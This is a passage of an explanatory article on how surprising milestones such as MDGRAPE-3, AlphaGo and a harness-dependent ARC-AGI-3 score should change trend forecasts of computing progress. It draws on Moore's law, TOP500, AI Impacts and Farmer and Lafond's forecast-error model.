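# How surprising technical milestones should change forecasts of computing progress

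## Computing trends and what a milestone can tell a forecaster

Electronic computers have become faster and cheaper at a fairly regular rate for as long as people have built them. Forecasters in industry, economics and AI research extend these trends to estimate when computers will reach a given level of performance. A milestone is a dated, public demonstration that a machine or system has reached a stated level, such as the first supercomputer to pass one exaflop (a quintillion calculations a second). Sometimes a milestone comes years earlier than the trend implied. The surprise is the gap between the observation and the trend, expressed either as a multiple (the machine is twice as fast as expected) or as time (it came two years early).

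After a surprising milestone, a forecaster has one new data point and several decades of old ones. Ignoring the new point could mean missing a real change in the pace of progress. But if the point was a fluke, redrawing the whole curve to pass through it introduces an error that grows over time, because small differences in yearly growth compound. How much to revise the forecast also depends on which trend the forecaster started from, and researchers agree on that less than one might expect given the fame of Moore's law.

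### Logarithmic scales and doubling times

A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. On ordinary graph paper, the last doubling takes up half the height and the first several look like a flat line along the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. A machine twice as fast as expected then sits the same distance above the line in 1975 as in 2025, so forecasters can compare surprises across decades.

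The slope of the line is the rate of progress. If a metric (the quantity whose progress one tracks) grows by a fraction r each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

Growth of 41% a year gives a doubling time of two years, and 49% a year gives 1.7. A metric that grows fivefold each year (r = 4) doubles every 5.2 months. The usual shortcut for interest rates, dividing 70 by the percentage, is inaccurate at these rates. For 49% it gives 1.4 years, which is too low. Researchers also quote growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly multiple. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

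### The main series and their current rates

The best-known series counts components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components at which the cost per component was lowest, rather than the largest number a manufacturer could fit. Adding components divides the cost of a chip among more of them, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the lowest-cost number was about 50. It had been doubling every year, and Moore projected the trend forward a decade, to 65,000 components by 1975.

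Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) lowered his forecast growth rate. He split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought cleverness could add perhaps another factor of four, so he forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His data did not yet show a slowdown; he based the forecast on the causes of past growth. Moore's law is still usually stated as a doubling every two years, although *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) cites several studies which argue that physical limits are now slowing it.

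Price-performance, the computing performance a dollar buys, matters more to anyone asking what people will be able to afford. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Growth was very uneven over that period. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A trend line fitted in mid-2024 would have suggested that progress had stalled.

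The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, a linear algebra benchmark. According to TOP500 (2018), the first leader ran at 59.7 gigaflops (billions of calculations a second) and the leader in June 2018 ran at 122 petaflops, about two million times faster, which is a doubling every 14 months. In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place with 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026), which makes the doubling time since 2018 about 23 months. Had the earlier pace held, some machine would have reached that speed in mid-2023, about three years before LineShine set its record.

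Growth slowed earlier further down the list. The machine in last place improved by 90% a year from 1994 to 2008 and by 55% a year after that, HPCwire (2015) reported. The November 2026 edition had only 27 new machines, and its total performance rose 4.4% in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The list's organisers say growth has moved to AI data centres, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Most of those data centres are outside the ranking, so slow growth on the list is weak evidence of a stall in computing.

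Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has grown much faster than any of these. According to Epoch AI, it has grown fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 for cheaper computation, roughly in line with the price-performance series. A surprise in training compute may therefore reflect changes in budgets more than changes in engineering.

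The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining models' results on many tests into one scale. At the frontier, it has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index has no doubling time because its scale has no natural zero. Time horizon, another measure of capability, does have a doubling time. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

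The table converts these rates to common units. The supercomputer rows and the last column are arithmetic from the figures above.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, Moore's 1965 rate | to 1975 | ×2 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| Components per chip, Moore's 1975 forecast | from about 1980 | ×1.41 | 24 months | 6.6 years |
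| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | ×1.49 | 21 months | 5.8 years |
| Fastest supercomputer | 1993–2018 | ×1.79 | 14 months | 4.0 years |
| Fastest supercomputer | 2018–2026 | ×1.44 | 23 months | 6.4 years |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | ×5 | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |

### Noise, level shift or slope change

Suppose a metric has doubled every two years for decades. Its trend value today is 1, and a new machine scores 2. The machine is two years ahead of the trend, and a forecaster can interpret that in three ways.

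A surprising milestone may be noise. Perhaps the benchmark happened to suit the machine, a government paid for a far bigger machine than usual, or somebody measured badly. In that case, the forecast should not change. Because the record can only go up, noise shows up afterwards as a gap, which here is two years with no new record while the trend catches up.

A milestone that arrives two years early may reflect a level shift, a one-off jump after which progress continues at the old rate. Every later milestone then also comes exactly two years earlier than previously forecast.

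Or this machine may be the first visible result of a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of growth. A forecaster can't calculate the new rate from the milestone alone, because it depends on when the faster growth began. If the metric was last on trend four years ago, it has since grown by a factor of 8 instead of the 4 the trend predicted, and the doubling time has dropped from 24 months to 16.

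| Reading | Value in 1 year | Value in 10 years | Years until the metric passes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (trend value) | 1.4 | 32 | 20 |
| Level shift | 2.8 | 64 | 18 |
| Slope change | 3.4 | 362 | 12 |

After ten years, the slope-change forecast is nearly six times the level-shift forecast and eleven times the unchanged trend. After one year, though, the slope-change and level-shift forecasts differ by less than a fifth, which ordinary scatter in the data can easily hide. Telling a slope change from a level shift therefore takes the longest, even though it affects the long-term forecast most.

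The figure of 362 is uncertain because a single milestone doesn't show when the faster pace began. If that pace began only two years ago, the metric would now be doubling every year and would reach 2,048 in a decade. If it began eight years ago, the metric would reach about 152 in the same time.

AI chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, according to Epoch AI, well above the 49% average. The gain came as spending shifted to a new generation of chips after a long flat stretch, so it looks more like a periodic jump within an unchanged long-run trend than a faster pace. Gains from the next generation will be better evidence of whether the pace has changed.

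### The dispute over the long-run curve

So far the example has assumed a known trend with a constant doubling time. This is the simplest model and the usual default, and it has critics on both sides.

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 across the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The points curve upwards even on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time shrinks. He argues that this happens because each technology starts slowly, speeds up and flattens, but a successor takes over before the flattening matters. A forecaster who fits a line only to the latest technology will see it slow down and miss its replacement. The economist William Nordhaus built a series going back to calculation by hand and found a sharp acceleration around the Second World War. In 2011, Béla Nagy and co-authors tested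 six long series on information technology and rejected a constant exponential rate in every one.

These results show that one straight line does not fit the whole record, but they are less informative about the next ten years. A straight line would fit poorly whether the growth rate changed once, in the 1940s, or has risen continuously, but only a continuous rise implies faster growth in the future. A rough fit to Kurzweil's plot, carried forward from 2023, gives about a thousandfold gain in price-performance by 2030, while a constant doubling time of about two years gives about tenfold. The Kurzweil fit requires performance per dollar to more than double every year. Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% for 2023 to 2025 is well below that, though a defender of the curve could point to the pace since mid-2024.

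Other researchers see a slowdown. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that the cheapest graphics chips (GPUs) were taking 10 to 16 years to become ten times cheaper per calculation. The same drop took four years at the trend rate of the previous 25 years, and eight at the 75-year trend rate. The group saw no slowdown within its own data, which began around 2011. The slowdown appears only when those data are compared with older series that used somewhat different measures.

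That comparison is awkward, as Katja Grace of AI Impacts explained (2017), because points accurate only to within three orders of magnitude are good enough for a trend that crosses ten or fifteen, but errors that large could hide half an order of magnitude of real progress in the last few years. She still thought the slowdown was probably real. Her group also warned that they had looked for errors when a result seemed unbelievable, so the errors that remained probably lean towards believable results. Anyone checking a surprising milestone faces the same temptation to check unbelievable results more closely than believable ones.

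Coyle and Hampton fitted a line with two bends, fixed beforehand at 2005 and 2015, to the cost of computation on CPUs. The first bend follows the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, allowing designers to keep raising clock speeds. The second serves mainly to space the periods evenly. Their rates are in base-10 logarithms, so the "8%" decline they give for GPUs means about 21% more performance per dollar each year. The cost of CPU computation halved every 1.5 years in 2000–2005, every 3.4 years in 2005–2015, and about every 21 years in 2015–2022. For GPUs, the halving time rose from 2.1 years before 2015 to 3.7 years after.

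Forecasters should not give the 21-year figure much weight. It averages four benchmarks, and costs rose on one of them but halved about every six years on another, integer throughput. When Coyle and Hampton added GPUs to the index, the halving time since 2015 was 16 years if they assumed that GPUs ended up as 5% of use, and under four years if they assumed 50%. The slowdown in general-purpose processors looks well established. The case is weaker for the chips that AI developers buy, because Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 years implies faster progress than the GPU rate Coyle and Hampton found, although they counted only 32-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI's measure also covers other number formats.

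Whether a milestone counts as a surprise depends on which trend the forecaster uses as a baseline. A chip that in 2025 offered ten times the performance per dollar of the best chip of 2017 would be four years late on the 25-year trend, which predicted it for 2021. It would be on time on the 75-year trend. On the slower trend of the 2010s, at about twelve years per factor of ten, it would be four years early, since it was not due until 2029. A forecaster who chooses the baseline after seeing the chip can get any of these answers, so forecasters have to choose it beforehand.

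## Measuring how early a milestone came

Once a forecaster has fixed the baseline, working out how early a milestone came is simple arithmetic, but the result is meaningful only if the milestone and the trend measure the same quantity. Announcements of record-breaking computers often use a different measure from the records they supposedly beat. For example, MDGRAPE-3, a Japanese supercomputer from 2006, was between two and a half years early and more than a year late, depending on what it is compared with.

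### MDGRAPE-3 and the TOP500 trend

On 19 June 2006 the research institute RIKEN, with SGI Japan and Intel, announced MDGRAPE-3, a machine with a theoretical peak of one petaflop (a quadrillion calculations a second), according to Pink Tentacle's *Petaflops level supercomputer to be unveiled* (2006). IBM's BlueGene/L, which led the TOP500 list that month, had run the Linpack benchmark at 0.28 petaflops. In *MDGrape-3 does 1 Petaflop/s*, Leitl (2006) circulated a news story that priced MDGRAPE-3 at $9 million and called it the first machine to reach a petaflop. Engadget expected it to top the charts (*Japanese supercomputer breaks the petaflop barrier*).

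If a metric grows by a factor g each year, and a machine scores R times the trend value, then

years early = ln R / ln g

TOP500's *June 2006* (2006) lists BlueGene/L at 280.6 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop) and the Earth Simulator, the leader in 2002, at 35.86. The top speed had grown 7.8-fold in four years, or 67% a year. A petaflop is 3.56 times BlueGene/L's speed, which would take ln 3.56 / ln 1.67 = 2.5 years to reach at that rate, so MDGRAPE-3 reached a petaflop two and a half years early. Measuring growth from the first list in 1993 instead gives two years.

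This calculation compares a theoretical peak with a measured speed. BlueGene/L's theoretical peak was 367 teraflops, and the Earth Simulator's was 40.96. Comparing theoretical peaks reduces the lead to 1.8 years.

Even that figure is generous because of how RIKEN's engineers counted operations. *Protein Explorer* (Taiji, Narumi and colleagues, 2003) had described the design three years earlier. The machine simulates the movement of molecules, and most of the work is calculating the forces between atoms that are not chemically bonded. The custom chips calculate only those forces, and ordinary computers attached to them do everything else. Each chip has 20 force pipelines, each doing about 33 operations per clock cycle at 250 million cycles a second, which comes to 165 gigaflops. For electrostatic forces, however, 16 of those 33 operations are a single function that one circuit calculates using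 a stored table, which the engineers considered equivalent to 16 ordinary operations. Most of the arithmetic is also in 32-bit precision.

MDGRAPE-3 was much slower on real work than its peak speed. *A 55 TFLOPS simulation of amyloid-forming peptides from yeast prion Sup35* (2006) reports a sustained speed of 55 teraflops on a system with a nominal peak of 415, or 13% of peak. The team later raised the sustained speed to 185 teraflops, and that simulation received an honorable mention in the Gordon Bell prizes at the supercomputing conference SC06. The team cites a 2005 simulation of solidification on BlueGene/L that ran at just over 100 teraflops. A rise from there to 185 in one year is close to the usual 67%. The comparison is rough because the simulations did different things, but it suggests that MDGRAPE-3's useful speed was about on trend.

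The petaflop machine was late compared with its predecessors, the GRAPE series of special-purpose computers that RIKEN and the University of Tokyo had built since the late 1980s. GRAPE-4 was the first computer to pass a teraflop of nominal peak speed, in 1995, and a successor reached 78 teraflops in 2001. At that pace, a petaflop was due between mid-2004 and early 2005. Taiji and colleagues had also announced in 2003 that they would finish the petaflop machine in 2006, so anyone following special-purpose computers had three years' notice.

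MDGRAPE-3 was never on the TOP500 trend because it had no Linpack result. Leitl warned in a news story that its specialised hardware might make it ineligible for the list. A year later, the highest-ranked Japanese system was a cluster at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, in 14th place (TOP500, 2007).

MDGRAPE-3 did provide some evidence about specialised chips. Taiji and colleagues argued that general-purpose processors were getting about ten times faster every five years while the underlying chip technology improved thirtyfold, because ordinary processors could not keep many more arithmetic units busy, whereas a chip that does one kind of calculation can use them all. MDGRAPE-3 was consistent with that argument, but it gave little information about when general-purpose machines would reach a petaflop. The 2002–2006 trend put that milestone at the end of 2008. In August 2009 Silicon UK reported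 that IBM's Roadrunner led the list at 1.105 petaflops. The same article reported that a new RIKEN cluster ran Linpack at 97.94 teraflops, less than a tenth of the speed RIKEN had claimed for MDGRAPE-3 three years before.

### Common mismatches

Four mismatches account for many false surprises:

- The milestone is a peak speed and the trend is a sustained speed. The gap between them varies too much for a standard correction. RIKEN's later K computer ran Linpack at 8.162 petaflops, 93.0% of its peak, according to RIKEN (2011). BlueGene/L managed 76%.
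- The milestone comes from a special-purpose machine and the trend from general-purpose ones. Alan Gara, chief architect of BlueGene/L, pointed out in Leitl's news story that all the chips in his machine could communicate with each other. MDGRAPE-3 didn't need that, and leaving it out saved money and power.
- The milestone is a laboratory device or a first demonstration, and the trend follows products in regular use. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month in 1858, as Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, recounts, and its replacement took another eight years. It needed 16 hours for a message of 98 words, so a ship was quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.
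- The milestone is about total performance and the trend is about performance per dollar. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years early in energy released per unit of weight, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but the group found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives.

MDGRAPE-3 looked most impressive on cost. RIKEN gave a figure of $15 per gigaflop, compared with $140 for BlueGene/L and $8,000 for the Earth Simulator. But the companies that supplied the hardware had paid part of the cost. MDGRAPE-3 also ran actual simulations at only 13% of its peak speed, which raises the figure from $15 to about $115 per gigaflop. BlueGene/L would also lose some speed on a real simulation, so MDGRAPE-3 probably kept an advantage, but one much smaller than the ninefold difference between the original figures.

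### Two scores for one AI model

AI models add another mismatch because their scores depend on the test harness, the software that shows a model each situation, collects its moves and determines what it can carry over from one step to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, all of which humans can solve.

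Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% under the Standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting. Under the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none", and cost less to run.

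Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. With the same harness, the change is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

A forecaster could also compare the two models with OpenAI's features switched on, but that requires a new score for the old model. OpenAI had run a similar test a few weeks earlier, tripling its scores by retaining reasoning and condensing conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). If scores also tripled on the puzzles behind the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%, compared with Astra's 99.9%. Astra made a large jump either way, but the mixed comparison also attributes the harness's contribution to the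 model.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and now plans to publish both the Standard and adapter scores. The adapter score may be more relevant to someone who wants to know what OpenAI's customers can do. But it is less useful for measuring a trend, because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for further progress.

### The years-early measure

Researchers at AI Impacts needed a measure that would work for ships and explosives as well as computers. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* they define a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above extrapolation, and calculate its size as

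years early = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value

In one example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development then raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses the logarithms of the values, and the formula then serves the same purpose as the one for MDGRAPE-3.

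Subtracting the elapsed time prevents a late catch-up from counting as a surprise. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once, the formula gives zero. The subtraction also reduces the measured surprise of the 2025 jump in AI chip performance per dollar, which followed a flat stretch.

Estimating the past rate takes more judgement. AI Impacts uses the average rate between the first and last points of a period that a researcher picks by eye, and assumes linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly show something else. The researchers keep the old rate after a single jump but start a new trend after two in a row. They call a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier points formed a clear trend, because a point far from a badly defined line isn't very surprising. A discontinuity without that label may appear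 many years early mostly because the data are thin.

The number of years by which a milestone came early also depends heavily on how fast the metric normally improves. MDGRAPE-3 was 3.56 times as fast as the supercomputer trend predicted, which put it two and a half years ahead. On a metric that grows 2% a year, the same factor would equal 64 years of progress. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years as discontinuities, and a supercomputer in 2006 would have needed about 170 times the trend speed to qualify. So the absence of ten-year jumps in a fast-moving field doesn't show that its progress is smooth. It helps to report a surprise both as a multiple and in years.

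### The choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel and far larger than any other ship afloat, was launched in 1858. AI Impacts had no long data series on the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. The stand-in seems fair, since the world's largest ship three years before the launch was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. By the measure of cargo capacity used at the time, the *Great Eastern* came to 22,990 tons, compared with the navy's 1852 record of 3,759.

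At the rate AI Impacts used, about 0.4% a year, this sixfold jump equals about four centuries of exponential growth. But the warships had grown by about 0.8% a year more recently, from 1804 to 1852. At that rate, the jump equals about 210 years of growth, still assuming an exponential trend.

The researchers found that a hyperbola also fitted the data well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, with c negative, so the expression in brackets shrinks over time. When it reaches zero, the tonnage becomes infinite. For the navy's ships that happens in about 1869. On this curve a ship of any size is due by then, so a ship launched in 1858 can't be more than 11 years early.

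| Measure of the *Great Eastern* | Assumed trend | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnage | Exponential, AI Impacts' rate | 416 |
| Displacement (weight) | Exponential, AI Impacts' rate | 407 |
| Tonnage | Exponential, 1804–1852 rate | about 210 |
| Displacement (weight) | Hyperbola | 13 |
| Tonnage | Hyperbola | 11 |

Later ships provide a check on these figures. A longer ship appeared in 1899, one with greater gross tonnage in 1901, and one with room for more passengers in 1913. Other shipbuilders took 41 to 55 years to catch up, far less time than the exponential implied and far more than the hyperbola did. The hyperbola had fitted past data better than the exponential, but it failed within a decade or so because it predicted an infinitely large ship. A machine appears less early when measured against a curve that accelerates more, so forecasters who use Kurzweil's upward-curving line for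 computing should expect a milder version of the effect seen with the hyperbola.

### Thresholds

Some metrics count only entries that meet another condition. Atlantic crossing speed, for example, counts only craft that complete the crossing. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liners, and AI Impacts calculates that their flight was 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed.

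Aircraft had become that fast gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners did not average until around 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and an Atlantic crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes kept getting faster for sixteen years without affecting the crossing record. When their range became long enough, the record jumped to reflect all those gains at once.

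AI Impacts also examined airspeed records, which have no such distance requirement. Between 1903 and 1976 it found only one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956. The 351-year figure is accurate for crossing the Atlantic but badly misleading as a measure of progress in aircraft engineering.

The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was a stronger case. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so it must start out extremely fast to cover the distance. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, Grace puts the minimum speed for the shortest Atlantic crossing at about 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross would therefore break the speed record by a huge margin. She argues that someone who followed the trends in rocket speed and range could have predicted the jump.

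AI tests that give credit only for finishing a long task can make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% per step it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. A forecaster should therefore check the error rate per step before concluding that progress has sped up.

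### How far AlphaGo was ahead of the Go trend

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated, in stones, how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo and its successor were. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and one stone is worth roughly one amateur rank. Christiano treated a stone as a fixed gap in Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings gives their expected results. DeepMind equated one stone with 230 Elo points.

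Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 the best of them played at 4 or 5 dan, a strong amateur level. About four years later an early version of AlphaGo was 4 or 5 stones stronger, which was roughly on trend, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater computing power during play. The next system, AlphaGo Zero (which Christiano calls AlphaZero), added about eight stones. He estimated that this put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend and attributed about 3 of those to computing power. The remaining 4 to 7 stones equal 4 to 7 years of progress at the earlier rate, and he settled on "maybe" six years.

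Later the same day he redid the sum in Elo points. The new system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old pace of about 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in 5, a lead of 11 years. He took off at least two years for hardware used during play. He also thought that ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top, and he reduced the lead to 7 to 9 years. He then said that his overall best guess was probably 10, partly because he had understated the progress DeepMind made before the Lee Sedol match. One well-informed person's estimate had moved from about 6 years to 10 in a few hours, so any single figure for AlphaGo should have wide error bars.

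Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI progress could be abrupt, suspected that someone had searched the record in hindsight for a metric that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and said that Elo was the obvious one to use. Christiano replied that his stones were already Elo differences, and that the graph behind his trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. His reply addresses the charge of hindsight, but it doesn't show that a fixed number of Elo points represents the same amount of progress among professionals as among amateurs.

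The strength of rival programs matters too. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* notes that one of DeepMind's charts left out the most recent competitors, including Zen19X, which briefly reached the 7-dan range on a popular Go server in January 2016. Including Zen19X reduces AlphaGo's lead over other programs of the time, but it also suggests that the rest of the field had gained only two or three ranks since 2012, a little less than the trend implied.

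Whether to subtract the gains from hardware depends on the forecast. A forecast of when a program would beat a champion should include all of them, because DeepMind used that hardware in the match. To forecast how fast Go algorithms improve, we should subtract only the gains from hardware beyond its normal growth, since the old rate of one stone a year already included the benefit of faster computers.

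## How large the normal errors of trend forecasts are

MDGRAPE-3 came two and a half years early by the most favorable comparison. Whether that is a lot depends on how large the errors of trend forecasts usually are. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured these errors by making thousands of hindcasts and comparing them with what happened. A hindcast is a forecast that uses only the data available at some past date.

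### A random walk with drift

Their model follows y, the natural logarithm of what one unit of a technology costs:

y this year = y last year + μ + n

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shock n is drawn afresh each year from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. On this scale, a change of 0.69 is a factor of two, and a drift of −0.10 means that costs fall by roughly 10% a year.

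Shocks accumulate in this model because each year starts from where the last one ended. If a new process makes chips 20% cheaper than expected, they stay 20% cheaper than expected until another shock changes the cost. The more familiar method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms, treats each deviation as temporary, so a cost below the line this year should be back on it next year. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

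To forecast τ years ahead, they estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and extend it from the latest cost. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive in each of the τ years, and their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift will also be slightly off. Its variance is K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year, which contributes τ²K²/m. Dividing the expected squared error by K² gives a normalised error, which allows comparisons between steady technologies and erratic ones:

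normalised squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction at the front accounts for the forecaster having to estimate the volatility too. It doubles the result when m is 5 and adds only 6% when m is 37. Inside the second bracket, the τ term comes from future shocks and the τ²/m term from misjudging the drift. With 37 past changes and a ten-year horizon, the two terms are 10 and 2.7, so most of the error comes from future shocks and more history would hardly help. With five past changes, the terms are 10 and 20.

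### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. The list includes transistors, DRAM (a computer's working memory), neoprene rubber, beer and milk. For every possible past date, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes (m = 5) and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts in total.

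They then divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the formula's factor for the forecast horizon. If the model is right, the resulting errors for all technologies and horizons should follow the same Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails when there are few data points.

The errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this by adding autocorrelation, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their model, a fraction θ of each year's new shock carries over into the following year. Their estimates of θ for individual technologies averaged 0.25, which still left the predicted errors too small. A value of 0.63 matched the average errors well at nearly every horizon. In a comparison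 with 10,000 simulated data sets, the pooled errors were also consistent with the t-distribution when θ was 0.63 (p-values of 0.16 to 0.21), but not when it was 0.25 (0.001 to 0.011).

The match in average size is partly built in, since 0.63 was chosen to produce it. But a single number might not have fit all 20 horizons and the shape of the distribution together. The fit was not perfect. Errors one and two years ahead were larger than predicted, though at the edge of what chance could explain, and progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast.

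The fit also depends heavily on technologies other than computers. A long series produces far more hindcasts than a short one. Calculating from the lengths of the series, I find that American milk supplied 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, while the four hardware series (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes) supplied 1,013 between them. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much. Still, anyone who uses the pooled errors for computers is assuming that chips and milk deviate from their trends in the same way after adjusting for volatility.

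Errors shrank as the history length m rose to 16, roughly as expected if drift and volatility stay constant. This is evidence against discarding old data just because the pace might have changed, though fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test longer histories.

### Errors for transistors and DRAM

The cost of a transistor had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 over 38 years of data, so there are 37 past changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, without autocorrelation:

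τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7

standard error = 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86 log units

This leaves out the fraction at the front of the formula, which would raise the result to 0.88. Dividing 0.86 by the 0.50 log units of progress in a normal year gives 1.7 years, so about two-thirds of such forecasts should be right to within that margin. The central forecast is a 148-fold fall in cost, and the range within one standard error is 63-fold to about 350-fold.

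Autocorrelation replaces the 12.7 with

[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

which is 22.9 when θ is 0.63. The standard error rises to 1.15 log units, or 2.3 years. DRAM was more erratic, with a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38 over 36 changes. Its ten-year standard error is 1.36 log units without autocorrelation and 1.83 with it. The table gives the errors in years of progress.

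| Forecast horizon | Transistors, θ = 0 | Transistors, θ = 0.63 | DRAM, θ = 0 | DRAM, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Suppose transistors reach some price two years early. Relative to a forecast made ten years ago, that is 0.9 standard errors after accounting for autocorrelation, and a surprise at least that large should happen about one time in five. If the price was exactly on trend last year and is two years ahead now, the gap is about four standard errors, and the chance under the model is about one in 10,000. How surprising a two-year lead is therefore depends on when the metric was last on trend. The one in 10,000 figure is too extreme to take literally, because real errors at short horizons were larger than the model predicted.

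Faster-improving technologies are also more volatile. Across the 53, Farmer and Lafond fitted

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly rate of improvement

and this line accounts for 87% of the variation. They knew of no prior reason to expect it, and suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. By this line a technology with the transistor's drift should have a volatility of 0.40, so transistors were unusually steady and DRAM is the more typical case.

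Dividing volatility by drift gives about 0.8 years for a technology improving as fast as transistors and about one year for one whose costs fall 10% annually. The faster technology has much larger errors when they are measured as a multiple, but the two have similar errors when measured in years. A milestone that arrives two years early is therefore about equally surprising in both fields, at least for ordinary scatter.

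The line also gives a rough check on whether the jump in AI chips was unusual. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, or 0.40 log units, and for that growth rate the line implies a volatility of about 0.32. The 91% gain in 2025 is 0.65 log units, which is 0.25 above average. That is less than one standard deviation, so by this measure the gain was not unusual.

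### Moore's law and Wright's law as forecasting rules

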